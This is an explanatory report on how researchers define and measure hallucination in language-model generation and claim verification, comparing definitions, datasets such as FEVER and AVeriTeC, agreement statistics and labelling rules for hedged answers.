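# Defining and Measuring Hallucination in Text Generation and Claim Verification

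## The two tasks and where hallucination enters each

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output can read well and still contain a statement that is false, that the supplied document does not support, or that the model had no basis for judging true or false. People use the word hallucination for all three, but they are different faults, and a count of one is weak evidence about the others.

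Hallucination matters in two tasks, generation and claim verification. In generation, a model writes something for a reader, such as a summary, an answer, or a biography. In claim verification, which journalists call fact-checking, a model decides whether the evidence supports a statement that somebody else made. Developers use claim verification to address hallucination in generated text, but a model that checks claims usually also writes out its reasons, and those can contain hallucinations too.

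The term "hallucination" entered this field through machine translation. Researchers comparing the first neural translation systems with older statistical ones noticed that the neural systems tended to "sacrifice adequacy for the sake of fluency", but according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), they did not yet call this hallucination. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied the term to translations "completely untethered from the source material". Summarization researchers then adopted a broader definition. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. The meaning shifted again with models that answer without a source document,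 and *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces how the term came to cover fluent text that is wrong about the world. The older senses stayed in use, and *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus definition today.

### Generation

In every generation task, the model receives an instruction, sometimes with documents attached, and writes its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the input and on what it has already written. The content can come from the supplied text or from what the model learned in training and stored in its parameters (its "memory"). The finished text doesn't show which source a given word came from. Tasks differ in how much input the model receives.

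In summarization, the model receives the whole document. An extractive summarizer copies out the most important sentences and can add little. An abstractive summarizer puts the content into new words, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes it as more prone to hallucination for that reason. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary called him "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", and another called his Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, a former mayor. A third correctly placed the election in 2016, as did the journalist's own summary, but the article did not mention the year. The system supplied it from memory, and whether that counts as an error depends on what the evaluator wanted.

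In retrieval-augmented generation, a system answers from documents by turning the user's question into a query, retrieving passages, and giving them to the model along with the question. The search can miss the relevant passage, in which case the model may fill the gap from memory. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model may ignore it. Liu and colleagues construct an example with a question that falsely places Freedonia on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. The retrieved page explains that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The output still names a capital, "Freedstadt", and adds that it has a population of two million.

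When a model answers from memory, it receives only the question and no source text. The criterion "unsupported by the source" therefore cannot separate hallucinated statements from correct ones, and the evaluator has to compare the answer with an answer key or with facts about the world. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, a model's answer names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, for novels exploring alienation and surrealism. Jon Fosse won that prize, but the description of Murakami's novels is accurate, so the answer mixes a true statement with a false one.

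Long-form writing multiplies that problem because a page of biography may contain dozens of statements. One label for the page hides how many are wrong, so evaluators often split the text into atomic claims, which are single short statements that they can check one at a time. Earlier sentences also become input for later ones, so an early mistake can "snowball", as Kim and colleagues put it, when the model elaborates on its own false premise. Some long-form writing is supposed to contain inventions, and Maynez and colleagues remark that continuing a story requires a model to hallucinate. An added statement is a fault only relative to a reference, meaning whatever the evaluator judges it against: a source document, a retrieved passage, an answer key or the world.

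### Claim verification

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes the usual steps. The first step is to pick a claim worth checking. "Cubist art is beautiful" would not qualify, because no evidence could settle it. A search then collects evidence. Finally, a model or system called a verifier compares the claim with the evidence and returns a verdict and, in many systems, a rationale, which is text that gives the reasons for the verdict.

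Older systems used a separate component for each step, but a single language model can now run nearly all of them. In the pipeline of *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), the model splits a complex claim into sub-claims, retrieves and summarizes evidence for them, and then writes the justification and the verdict. Unsupported content can enter at several of these steps. A sub-claim may assert slightly more than the original claim did. The evidence summary may also contain invented details, which are hard to catch later. If the justification repeats an invented detail and an evaluator compares the justification only with the summary, the detail looks fully supported.

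In claim verification, hallucination most obviously enters through the rationale. A verifier may add an unsupported insertion, which is a factual statement that appears in neither the claim nor the evidence and does not follow from them. It may also add an irrelevant insertion, which has no bearing on whether the claim holds, even if it is true. The verdict is one label from a short list, so it can be wrong but cannot contain a made-up fact. The *Large Language Models Hallucination* survey observes that hallucination is less frequent where a model must choose among fixed options.

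So the inventions appear in the rationale and any damage appears in the verdict, but the first does not always cause the second. Guo and colleagues warn that a generated explanation can be plausible without representing how the system reached its decision. The rationale and verdict can even contradict each other. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) report a claim about Labor Day for which the model's written reasoning correctly concluded "refuted" while its verdict field read "supported".

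### Entailment, verdicts and two datasets

Entailment underlies all of this. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. Guo and colleagues treat verification as a form of entailment detection, and the three standard verdicts correspond to it fairly directly. "Supported" means that the evidence entails the claim, "refuted" means that it entails the claim's falsehood, and "not enough information" means that it does neither, in which case the verifier abstains. Guo and colleagues prefer "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because systems often assume that the evidence is correct, and a false claim can follow from mistaken evidence.

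Experiments on verification often use two datasets. For one of them, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages and wrote short claims, each about a single fact. They then altered the claims by rewording or negating them, swapping one entity or relation for another, or making them more general or more specific. In a second round, annotators who did not know the original sentence gave each of the 185,445 claims one of the three verdicts and, for "supported" and "refuted", recorded the sentences that justified it. Some claims need several sentences as evidence. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, for example, a reader needs one page that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank.

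In FEVER, a system gets credit for a "supported" or "refuted" verdict only if it also returns correct evidence. The dataset's first baseline system got 50.91% of verdicts right, but only 31.87% when the evidence also had to be right, so a right verdict is weak proof that a verifier used the evidence. Part of the gap may come from correct evidence being marked wrong, since the regular annotators found only about 72% of the evidence sentences found by a group working without time limits.

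How strictly to read entailment is a judgement call. Thorne and colleagues say that "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, but it does so only for a reader who knows that Hawaii is not part of Fiji. Yet they told annotators that a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because she might hold two citizenships. Both decisions are sensible, but if human annotators may use some background knowledge, it is hard to say that a verifier hallucinates whenever it does the same.

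Claims made by altering Wikipedia sentences are also unlike the ones journalists check. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) addresses this with a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had investigated. For each claim, an annotator broke the investigation into questions and answers, with an average of 2.6 questions, and supported the answers with web pages published before the claim where possible. A second annotator, who saw only the claim and these question-and-answer pairs, then wrote a verdict and a justification. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated the process, and if the disagreement remained, the team dropped the claim.

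AVeriTeC adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". It covers claims on which sources legitimately disagree and claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context. The written justifications may also use common sense to go beyond the evidence. For example, if the claim is that half of a group had received a vaccine by February 1st, and the evidence gives 33% on January 31st, the justification may include the reasoning that such a jump in one day is unlikely. Anyone counting unsupported insertions has to decide whether to count a sentence like that or treat it as a fair inference.

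Both datasets are getting old. AVeriTeC's time-ordered splits protect against leaks only if a model's training data end before the test claims begin, and the last of those claims date from December 2021. A current model's training data very probably include many of the claims and their published fact-checks, and certainly include a good deal of Wikipedia. The model may therefore reach the right verdict from memory, making little use of the supplied evidence.

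### Counting agreement and error

Accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference labels. It is easy to interpret, but *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) points out that accuracy can mislead when one label dominates. In AVeriTeC's test set, 62% of claims are labeled "refuted", so a program that answers "refuted" every time scores 62%.

When a labeller checks outputs for hallucination, "positive" means that the output contains one. A false positive is a sound output that the labeller flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. A false negative is a hallucinated output that the labeller misses, and the false negative rate is the share of hallucinated outputs that it misses.

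Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, provide a case extreme enough to show why these distinctions matter. They took 300 answers that a small model, Mistral-7B, had given to general-knowledge questions. A human annotator labelled each one for factual correctness, and so did an LLM judge, a language model prompted to label another model's output, in this instance OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their published rates and error counts give this table:

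| | Judge: hallucinated | Judge: not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Human: hallucinated | 153 | 0 |
| Human: not hallucinated | 144 | 3 |

The judge's false negative rate is zero, and its false positive rate is 98% (144 out of 147). Its accuracy is 52% (156 out of 300), which sounds only mediocre.

Cohen's kappa gives a better idea of how bad this is. It takes the observed agreement, $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that two labellers would reach by chance given how often each uses each label, and divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

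$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here the human flags 51% of the answers and the judge 99%. By chance, both would label an answer "hallucinated" in 0.51 × 0.99 of cases and "not hallucinated" in 0.49 × 0.01, so $p_e$ is about 0.510. Kappa is (0.520 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510), or about 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Two human annotators who independently labelled 300 answers in the same study reached a kappa of 0.81.

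Several variants of Cohen's kappa estimate chance agreement differently. Thorne and colleagues use Fleiss's version, which handles more than two labellers, and report 0.68 for five people labelling the same FEVER claims. For a single set of AVeriTeC labels, Schlichtkrull and colleagues report 0.619 on a version that spreads chance evenly over the four labels and 0.503 on Fleiss's, which takes account of how common "refuted" is.

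### One set of answers, two rates

GPT-5.4 did so badly above largely because its prompt had it judge whether the short answer key supported everything in the answer, and Mistral-7B's answers often contained more than the key did. Valjakka and colleagues then had the same judge assess the same 300 answers for factual correctness, with instructions not to penalize a detail merely because the key lacked it. It flagged 176 answers instead of 297, and kappa rose to 0.62.

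From the same 300 answers, a team using the first prompt would report a hallucination rate of 99%, and a team using the second would report 59%. The rates differ because the first team counted answers that go beyond the key, while the second tried to count answers that are wrong. The first practice has precedent in *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), which has a category of "factual hallucinations" for names and other details that are true but that the source does not imply. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), annotators treated a wrong answer that came with an admission of uncertainty as an error but not as a hallucination, so a third team following that rule could report a lower rate than either.

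## Choosing what an output is judged against

Every definition of hallucination involves a choice like the one behind the 99% and 59% rates, but researchers often don't state it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners for *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, and found no agreement on what the word means.

A small case shows where the definitions part. Suppose a model has to summarize the source text "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries eight lanes", which happens to describe the Sydney Harbour Bridge. It might write any of these sentences:

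- "It opened in 1923." The source contradicts this.
- "It is in Sydney." This is true, but the source doesn't mention it.
- "It cost 90 million pounds." This is false, and the source gives no cost.
- "Steel bridges need repainting." This is true and has no place in the summary.

Everyone would call the wrong opening date a hallucination. The other sentences are where the choice of definition matters.

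### Support from the source

Under the source-support rule of Maynez and colleagues, "It is in Sydney" is a hallucination even though it is true. Paraphrases of the document are not hallucinations, and neither is anything a reader can infer from it. Maynez and colleagues call content that is correct but missing from the document "factual hallucination", and they don't always regard it as a fault. They think a summarizer may draw on background knowledge if the result is a better summary that is still factual, much as a good sports report draws on the writer's knowledge of the game.

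The drawback of strictness depends on how often the additions are true. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles with five one-sentence summaries each, four by machines and one by the journalist, and had three trained annotators mark every unsupported span. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were additions, and over 90% of the additions were wrong, so "unsupported" was a fair proxy for "false". But these systems dated from 2020 or earlier, and those pretrained on large amounts of text already had the highest share of true additions. Current models have learned far more facts, so the proxy is probably much worse today.

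The same paper and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* both divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but they define the terms slightly differently. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses terms or concepts that are in the document, while an extrinsic one adds something new. The *Survey* classifies them by their logical relation to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the source dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic one is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when the source discusses COVID-19 vaccine trials without mentioning China and the summary has China starting trials.

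The two tests often agree, but not always. Maynez and colleagues label "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" intrinsic because Khan and the mayoralty both appear in the article. But the article neither confirms nor contradicts that he held the office, so the label looks extrinsic by the *Survey*'s test. They label the "Nigel" in "Nigel Goldsmith" extrinsic because the name is new, yet it plainly contradicts the article, which calls the man Zac, so the *Survey*'s test would make it intrinsic. The logical test is easier to apply because an annotator only has to compare two texts, without guessing how the model produced its words. This report uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in the logical sense from here on, except where a source redefines them.

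The *Survey*'s definition of hallucination is wider than either category. It covers content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and what counts as the source depends on the task. For a system that turns data into text, the source is a table. For a chatbot, it may be the earlier conversation, possibly with some background documents, and evaluators tolerate more invention there because they also want the conversation to be engaging. The *Survey* reports that researchers in question answering mostly treat world knowledge as the source. Being faithful to the source is then the same as being right about the world, so the term "hallucination" no longer separates the two, although it was coined to do so.

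The *Survey* judges an output by the source alone, so it counts it as hallucination when a model recites a real person's email address from its training data, because the address was not in the input. This is rather odd, since the model has committed a serious privacy failure but has not made the address up.

### The facts of the world and the training data

To cover answers given without a source document as well, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divided hallucinations into two families. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be checked against them. It is a contradiction if, for example, the model credits Thomas Edison with the telephone, and a fabrication if the model asserts that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. A faithfulness hallucination departs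 from what the user supplied, or from the model's own text. This family has three branches:

- *Instruction inconsistency*: the user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model answers "Paris".
- *Context inconsistency*: the supplied passage has the Nile rising in the Great Lakes region, and the summary puts its origin in mountain ranges.
- *Logical inconsistency*: the model correctly reduces an equation to 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

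*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for example, still uses this split. Its appeal is that it covers most of what users complain about, but it is awkward for counting because the families overlap. A summary that gets the Nile wrong contradicts both the passage and real-world facts. The answer "Paris" is also entirely true, so a rate that includes it partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

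*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) objects to all definitions of hallucination based on factuality. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with what the model had access to, meaning its input or its training data, and treats correctness about the world as a separate matter. It keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines them. An intrinsic hallucination is content that contradicts the input or that the input does not support. An extrinsic hallucination is content that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes.

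In one of Bang and colleagues' examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. In another example, the user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but counts as an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

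Drawing the line here makes sense because the two errors need different fixes. Newer information would correct the Tokyo answer, but a model that describes a nonexistent bookstore should be made to decline. Declining doesn't supply missing information, so a team that lumps the two errors together may choose the wrong fix. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) also adopts the distinction. It cites earlier work in which Augenstein and colleagues argue that judging factuality requires an outside authority, while hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use.

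Hardly anyone can search a model's training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. In one of their tests, PreciseWikiQA, a program writes short questions from Wikipedia pages, and any attempted answer that is incorrect or unverifiable counts as a hallucination. In practice, this is a factual test with Wikipedia as the answer key. It differs from other factual tests in that its questions are chosen to cover material the model presumably trained on.

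Of the tests mentioned so far, their test with invented names comes closest to isolating statements that a model had no grounds to make. They shuffle parts of real names to make species names such as "Penapis lusitanica", check a database to confirm that no such species exists, and ask the model to describe it. No page in the training data can support a description, so any confident description is made up.

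The rule that content isn't a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it faces a deeper objection, because web text supports many popular falsehoods. Huang and colleagues describe a model that credits Edison with inventing the light bulb because its training data repeat that misconception, and they call this a hallucination. Under the rule, Bang and colleagues would have to call it only a factual error. That is consistent and may help a developer find which part of the system to repair, but the distinction is unlikely to matter to a user who has just been told something false.

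Results collected by Bang and colleagues for two older models show how much the choice of reference can change a score. On a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which judges summaries against a supplied news article, GPT-4o hallucinated in 1.5% of its summaries and Llama-3.1-405B in 3.9%. The ranking reversed on PreciseWikiQA, where 45% of GPT-4o's attempted answers were wrong, against 27% for Llama. The reference is only part of the explanation, because the tasks also differ and Llama declined 57% of the questions while GPT-4o declined 4%.

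### Two rules for labelling an answer

Most of these definitions leave room for argument about particular cases. Valjakka and colleagues reduce the central disagreement to a pair of formulas. Let $a$ be an answer and $R$ the reference. Write $R \models c$ when the reference provides enough evidence for a claim $c$, and $R \models \neg c$ when it contradicts $c$. A label of 1 means "hallucinated". The support rule is

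$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = 1 \iff \exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\; R \not\models c$$

so a single claim that the reference does not support is enough. The correctness rule is

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = 1 \iff \exists\, c \in \text{claims}(a):\; R \models \neg c \;\lor\; \big(\text{verifiable}(c) \land \neg\,\text{true}(c)\big)$$

Here, an answer is hallucinated if the reference contradicts any of its claims, or if any of its claims is verifiable but untrue. A claim is verifiable if it gives a specific detail such as a date, name or number. It is true if a human annotator, following a written protocol and free to look things up, judged it correct.

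The rules agree on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the key. They disagree when a correct answer also includes a true detail that the key lacks. The support rule labels that answer hallucinated, but the correctness rule does not. Such answers account for much of the gap between 99% and 59%.

Valjakka and colleagues list only those four cases, but their formulas imply a fifth, in which the reference is wrong. Suppose the bridge text had a misprint and gave 1923. A summary that copied the misprint would pass the support rule but fail the correctness rule, because 1923 is a specific date and is wrong. A summary that silently corrected it to 1932 would fail both, because any summary that contradicts the reference fails the correctness rule, even if it is true. The correctness rule therefore also depends on the reference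 being right. Such errors occur in practice. Bang and colleagues found incorrect answers in the answer key of TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions about common misconceptions.

Because of the word "verifiable", annotators don't have to rule on vague statements. This is sensible, but an answer made up of vague falsehoods can pass as long as none of them conflicts with the key.

### One definition for all of them?

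Liu and colleagues argue that all these definitions are special cases of one. In their opening example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a question-answering researcher might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues think the two disagree only about unstated settings, and they propose stating those settings in a fixed order.

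1. Choose a *reference world*, $W = (S, H, R)$. $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $H$ the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and $R$ the rules that determine which combinations are allowed. The world can be a document, a database, a chess game or the real world.
2. Specify a *view function*, $V(W, x)$, which picks out the part of that world available to the model for a given input $x$. It may be the whole document, a few retrieved passages, or nothing.
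3. Specify a *conflict policy*, $P$, which settles what wins when sources disagree. "Retrieved documents override memory" is one such policy.
4. Split the output $y$ into its claims, $C(y)$, and apply a *truth function*, $T_{W,P}(x,c)$, which returns "true", "false" or "unknown" for each claim $c$.

The output is a hallucination if the truth function returns "false" for at least one claim. For the Holmes passage, the reply is a hallucination if the policy gives the passage priority over the real world, but not if the real world has priority.

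Whether this definition subsumes the earlier ones depends on how it treats the value "unknown". If the bridge text is the reference world, the truth function should return "unknown" for "It is in Sydney", because the text does not say where the bridge is, and only "false" counts as hallucination. Liu and colleagues state that a claim nobody can evaluate should not automatically be treated as a hallucination. When the model in their Freedonia example gives that fictional country a population of two million, they mark the figure "unknown" and count the output as hallucinated only because of its other claims. Yet Maynez and colleagues did count unsupported additions, which made up most of the hallucinations they found.

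The framework can catch such additions only with an extra stipulation. In Liu and colleagues' summarization example, one rule of the world is that the article is "a complete and authoritative description of the events". The article reports that a company missed its revenue forecast and that its chief executive blamed supply chains. In the summary, she praises the company's strong performance. The article alone doesn't rule that out, since she could have done both. But if the article is complete, whatever it leaves out did not happen, and the claim is false.

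Under that stipulation, the true sentence "It is in Sydney" counts as false. The stipulation also removes the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, because contradictions and additions now receive the same value. An evaluator could recover the distinction by running the truth function twice, first without treating the source as complete and then treating it as complete. A claim that is false both times contradicts the source, and a claim that changes from "unknown" to "false" is an addition. Liu and colleagues do not propose this, but their framework allows it.

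Some outputs that others call hallucination fall outside Liu and colleagues' definition whatever its settings. Nonsensical text, which the *Survey* includes, may contain no claim to evaluate. A model that answers "Paris" instead of translating the question makes no false claim. Liu and colleagues exclude this second case deliberately, because they treat ignoring an instruction as a different kind of error. That may well be a better use of the word, but it narrows Huang and colleagues' definition and does not subsume it.

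A lucky guess also isn't labeled a hallucination. The view function records what the model had access to, but the label depends only on whether the claim is false in the reference world. A model that had access to nothing and guessed the right opening year has therefore not hallucinated. This is a gap for anyone concerned about assertions made without grounds.

The formal definition is also in some tension with the way Liu and colleagues describe it. They present hallucination as inaccurate *internal* world modelling, and distinguish it from cases in which a model is internally uncertain but has been trained to sound confident. The formal definition refers only to the output, so a false claim counts regardless of the model's internal state. Liu and colleagues themselves write that a language model with an excellent internal world model could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements.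 The formal version seems the one to keep, since annotators can see a model's outputs but not its internal state.

The framework is still a very good checklist for anyone building a test, because it forces the builder to state what counts as true, what the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Liu and colleagues concede that outside artificial settings the reference world has to be bounded and dated, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, so an evaluator measures consistency with a named reference rather than truth itself. Their companion benchmark, *HalluWorld* (2026), avoids the problem by using gridworlds, chess and computer terminals. In chess, the position, the move history and the rules are all on record, and a chess engine can determine whether a piece is pinned or a move is legal. The record is complete without anyone having to stipulate that it is, which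 is true of few documents that people ask models to summarize.

### The bridge under each definition

The table applies each definition to the four sentences about the bridge, with the two-fact text as the source. "Yes" means the sentence counts as a hallucination.

| Definition | "Opened in 1923" | "In Sydney" | "Cost 90 million pounds" | "Steel bridges need repainting" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Yes, type arguable | Yes, extrinsic but factual | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic but factual |
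| *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic |
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, factuality and faithfulness | Yes, faithfulness | Yes, factuality and faithfulness | Yes, faithfulness |
| Bang and colleagues | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, intrinsic and extrinsic | Yes, intrinsic |
| Valjakka and colleagues, support rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
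| Valjakka and colleagues, correctness rule | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues, source as the world | Yes | No (unknown) | No (unknown) | No (unknown) |
| Liu and colleagues, source stipulated to be complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Liu and colleagues, real world as the world | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Under the definition of Maynez and colleagues, "1923" is intrinsic if the model scrambled the digits of 1932 and extrinsic if it brought in a new date, and readers can't tell which from the text alone. Huang and colleagues' category of context inconsistency seems to include harmless additions like Sydney. They illustrate the category with a contradiction, but they also treat it as an error when a model summarizing news about a "Dr. Kim" adds that Kim is from South Korea, which the news item neither states nor denies.

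The row for Bang and colleagues would change completely if the user had asked about the bridge without attaching a text. Sydney and the repainting would not count as hallucinations. The wrong date and the wrong cost would both be extrinsic hallucinations, as long as no page in the training data contained them.

"Unclear" appears because it is hard to say which subjects a complete source covers. If the text is complete only about this bridge, it leaves open whether steel bridges in general need paint. If instead everything it omits counts as false, then steel bridges do not need paint, which is absurd.

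The repainting column is the same as the Sydney column, except that Huang and colleagues might also call the remark a failure to follow the instruction to summarize. None of these definitions has a category for irrelevance itself. An evaluator who cares about irrelevant statements has to label them separately, because a count of hallucinations will either miss them or mix them with useful additions.

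### Which definition for which use

For a summary of a contract or a patient's notes, the support rule is usually the right choice. The reader wants to know what is in the document, and even a true addition from the model's memory is not in it. The rule's main drawback is that it penalizes useful background as well as invention. It also gives full marks to a summary that copies the source's mistakes. Where readers want context, as in a news digest, an evaluator could follow Maynez and colleagues in counting the additions and then checking which are true, though this takes a second round of work.

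The correctness rule fits better for questions answered from memory, because a short answer key is not meant to contain everything worth mentioning. Applying it takes more work, since someone has to look up every specific detail that the key lacks. The rule is also a poor test of a system that is supposed to answer from retrieved documents, because the system could ignore them, answer from memory and still score well as long as the documents contained nothing new.

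The approach of Bang and colleagues suits developers testing whether a model makes things up when it lacks the knowledge to answer. It is less suitable for outsiders, who cannot inspect the training data, and of little use for deciding whether to believe an answer. The two families of Huang and colleagues help sort complaints about a chatbot, but combining them into one rate would mix false statements with disobeyed instructions and arithmetic errors.

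Whichever rule an evaluator picks, a yes-or-no label treats all errors alike. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, compares two mistakes in the summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly recording that the patient was vomiting could lead to the wrong treatment, while wrongly recording that the patient's wife was vomiting probably would not. Every definition in the table gives both mistakes the same label. None of the definitions specifies how to label an answer that hedges, so evaluators must decide that separately.

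Claim verification has to treat the evidence as possibly incomplete, because the verdict "not enough information" presupposes it. If an evaluator stipulated that the evidence was complete, every claim it failed to support would count as refuted. With incomplete evidence as the reference world, the definition of Liu and colleagues counts an invented detail in a verifier's rationale as a hallucination only if the evidence contradicts it. The correctness rule flags only false details, but a true detail recalled from memory can also move a verdict away from what the evidence warrants. To find every unsupported detail, an evaluator needs the support rule, with the claim and the evidence together as the reference and a written policy on how much common sense a rationale may use.

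## Deciding whether hedged and uncertain answers count

Suppose somebody asks a model when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, and it answers, "The bridge may have opened in 1923." The year is wrong, but the answer is hedged. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on whether the definition requires a wrong answer to be confident, which is a separate choice from the choice of reference.

Kim and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it. They call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. One objection is that hedges may be worthless as warnings. If a model put "may" in front of everything it wrote, none of its errors would count, but its readers would be no better informed.

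Researchers are divided on whether hedged and uncertain answers count as hallucinations. Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-model papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. By their coding, 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Some of the coding is debatable. For example, they put the paper by Bang and colleagues under "any factual error", although that paper rejects factuality as the criterion.

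They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Twenty-three said that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so. "Uncertainty" here covered both hedges in the text and the statistical estimates that researchers use to spot likely errors. An author could separate those estimates from hallucination and still count a hedged falsehood as a hallucination, so the 23 answers do not necessarily all support Kim and colleagues' definition.

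### Asking the same question many ways

Kim and colleagues don't label an answer from its wording alone. They take a model, a question $Q$ with a known answer, and the original prompt $c_0$, and then assemble a set $\mathcal{V}(Q)$ of other ways to ask. These combine paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions, and different decoding settings, which control how much randomness goes into choosing each word. If the response to $c_0$ is right, there is nothing to label. If it is wrong, the question gets one of three labels, where $r(c)$ is the response under condition $c$, and $c$ ranges over the original prompt and all the variants:

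- *Semantic illusion*: $\exists c: \text{correct}(r(c))$. At least one response is right.
- *Expressed uncertainty*: $\forall c: \neg\text{correct}(r(c))$ and $\exists c: \text{uncertain}(r(c))$. No response is right, but at least one hedges or abstains.
- *Confabulation*: $\forall c: \neg\text{correct}(r(c)) \land \neg\text{uncertain}(r(c))$. Every response is wrong and none hedges.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. Kim and colleagues expect that rewording the question or changing the decoding will often fix semantic illusions, while fixing a confabulation probably requires outside information or retraining.

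They tested this on short factual questions with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each question had 30 paraphrases, five decoding settings and three instructions, all of which demanded the answer and nothing else. A second version of the test added a fourth instruction, which ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The initially wrong questions divided as follows:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
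|---|---|---|---|
| Three answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| With the fourth instruction | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Using 30 paraphrases per question is a lot of work, so Kim and colleagues labelled from subsets of the 30 to see how many an evaluator needs. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed with those from the full set at a kappa of about 0.8. They therefore recommend ten paraphrases and little or no randomness in decoding. The labels were also fairly stable across decoding settings. Llama's responses had identical wording only 34% of the time, but the labels agreed 85% of the time.

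### Where the labels can go wrong

The kappa of 0.8 shows that ten paraphrases give roughly the same labels as 30 from the same pool, but not that 30 are enough. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of variants correctly, and Llama 13%. If each variant were an independent try, the chance of no correct answer in ten would be $0.83^{10}$, or about 16%, for Gemma and $0.87^{10}$, or about 25%, for Llama. A model may therefore be able to answer a question labelled "confabulation" after ten paraphrases if it is given more of them.

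Kim and colleagues point out that adding prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because later answers cannot undo a correct one. They conclude that the confabulation rate is an upper bound on how often the knowledge is out of reach. At one point they add that extra variants can *only* turn confabulations into illusions, but under their own definition, a single new hedge turns a confabulation into expressed uncertainty. This happened to most confabulations when they added the fourth instruction. Hallucinations fell from 98% to 68% of initially wrong questions, although the model's answers to the original prompts had not changed. The 98% figure is no more natural than the 68%, since instructions such as "Output only the answer" leave a model little room to hedge.

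One correct response is also weak evidence of knowledge, because it may be luck. Suppose a model knows only that the bridge opened in one of 20 years and picks a year at random each time. It has a 40% chance of picking 1932 at least once in ten tries and a 79% chance in 30 tries. If it does, the question counts as a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases do not make the right answer more likely on average, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. An evaluator could require a minimum share of correct responses, but with medians as low as 13% and 17%, even a modest threshold would relabel many illusions.

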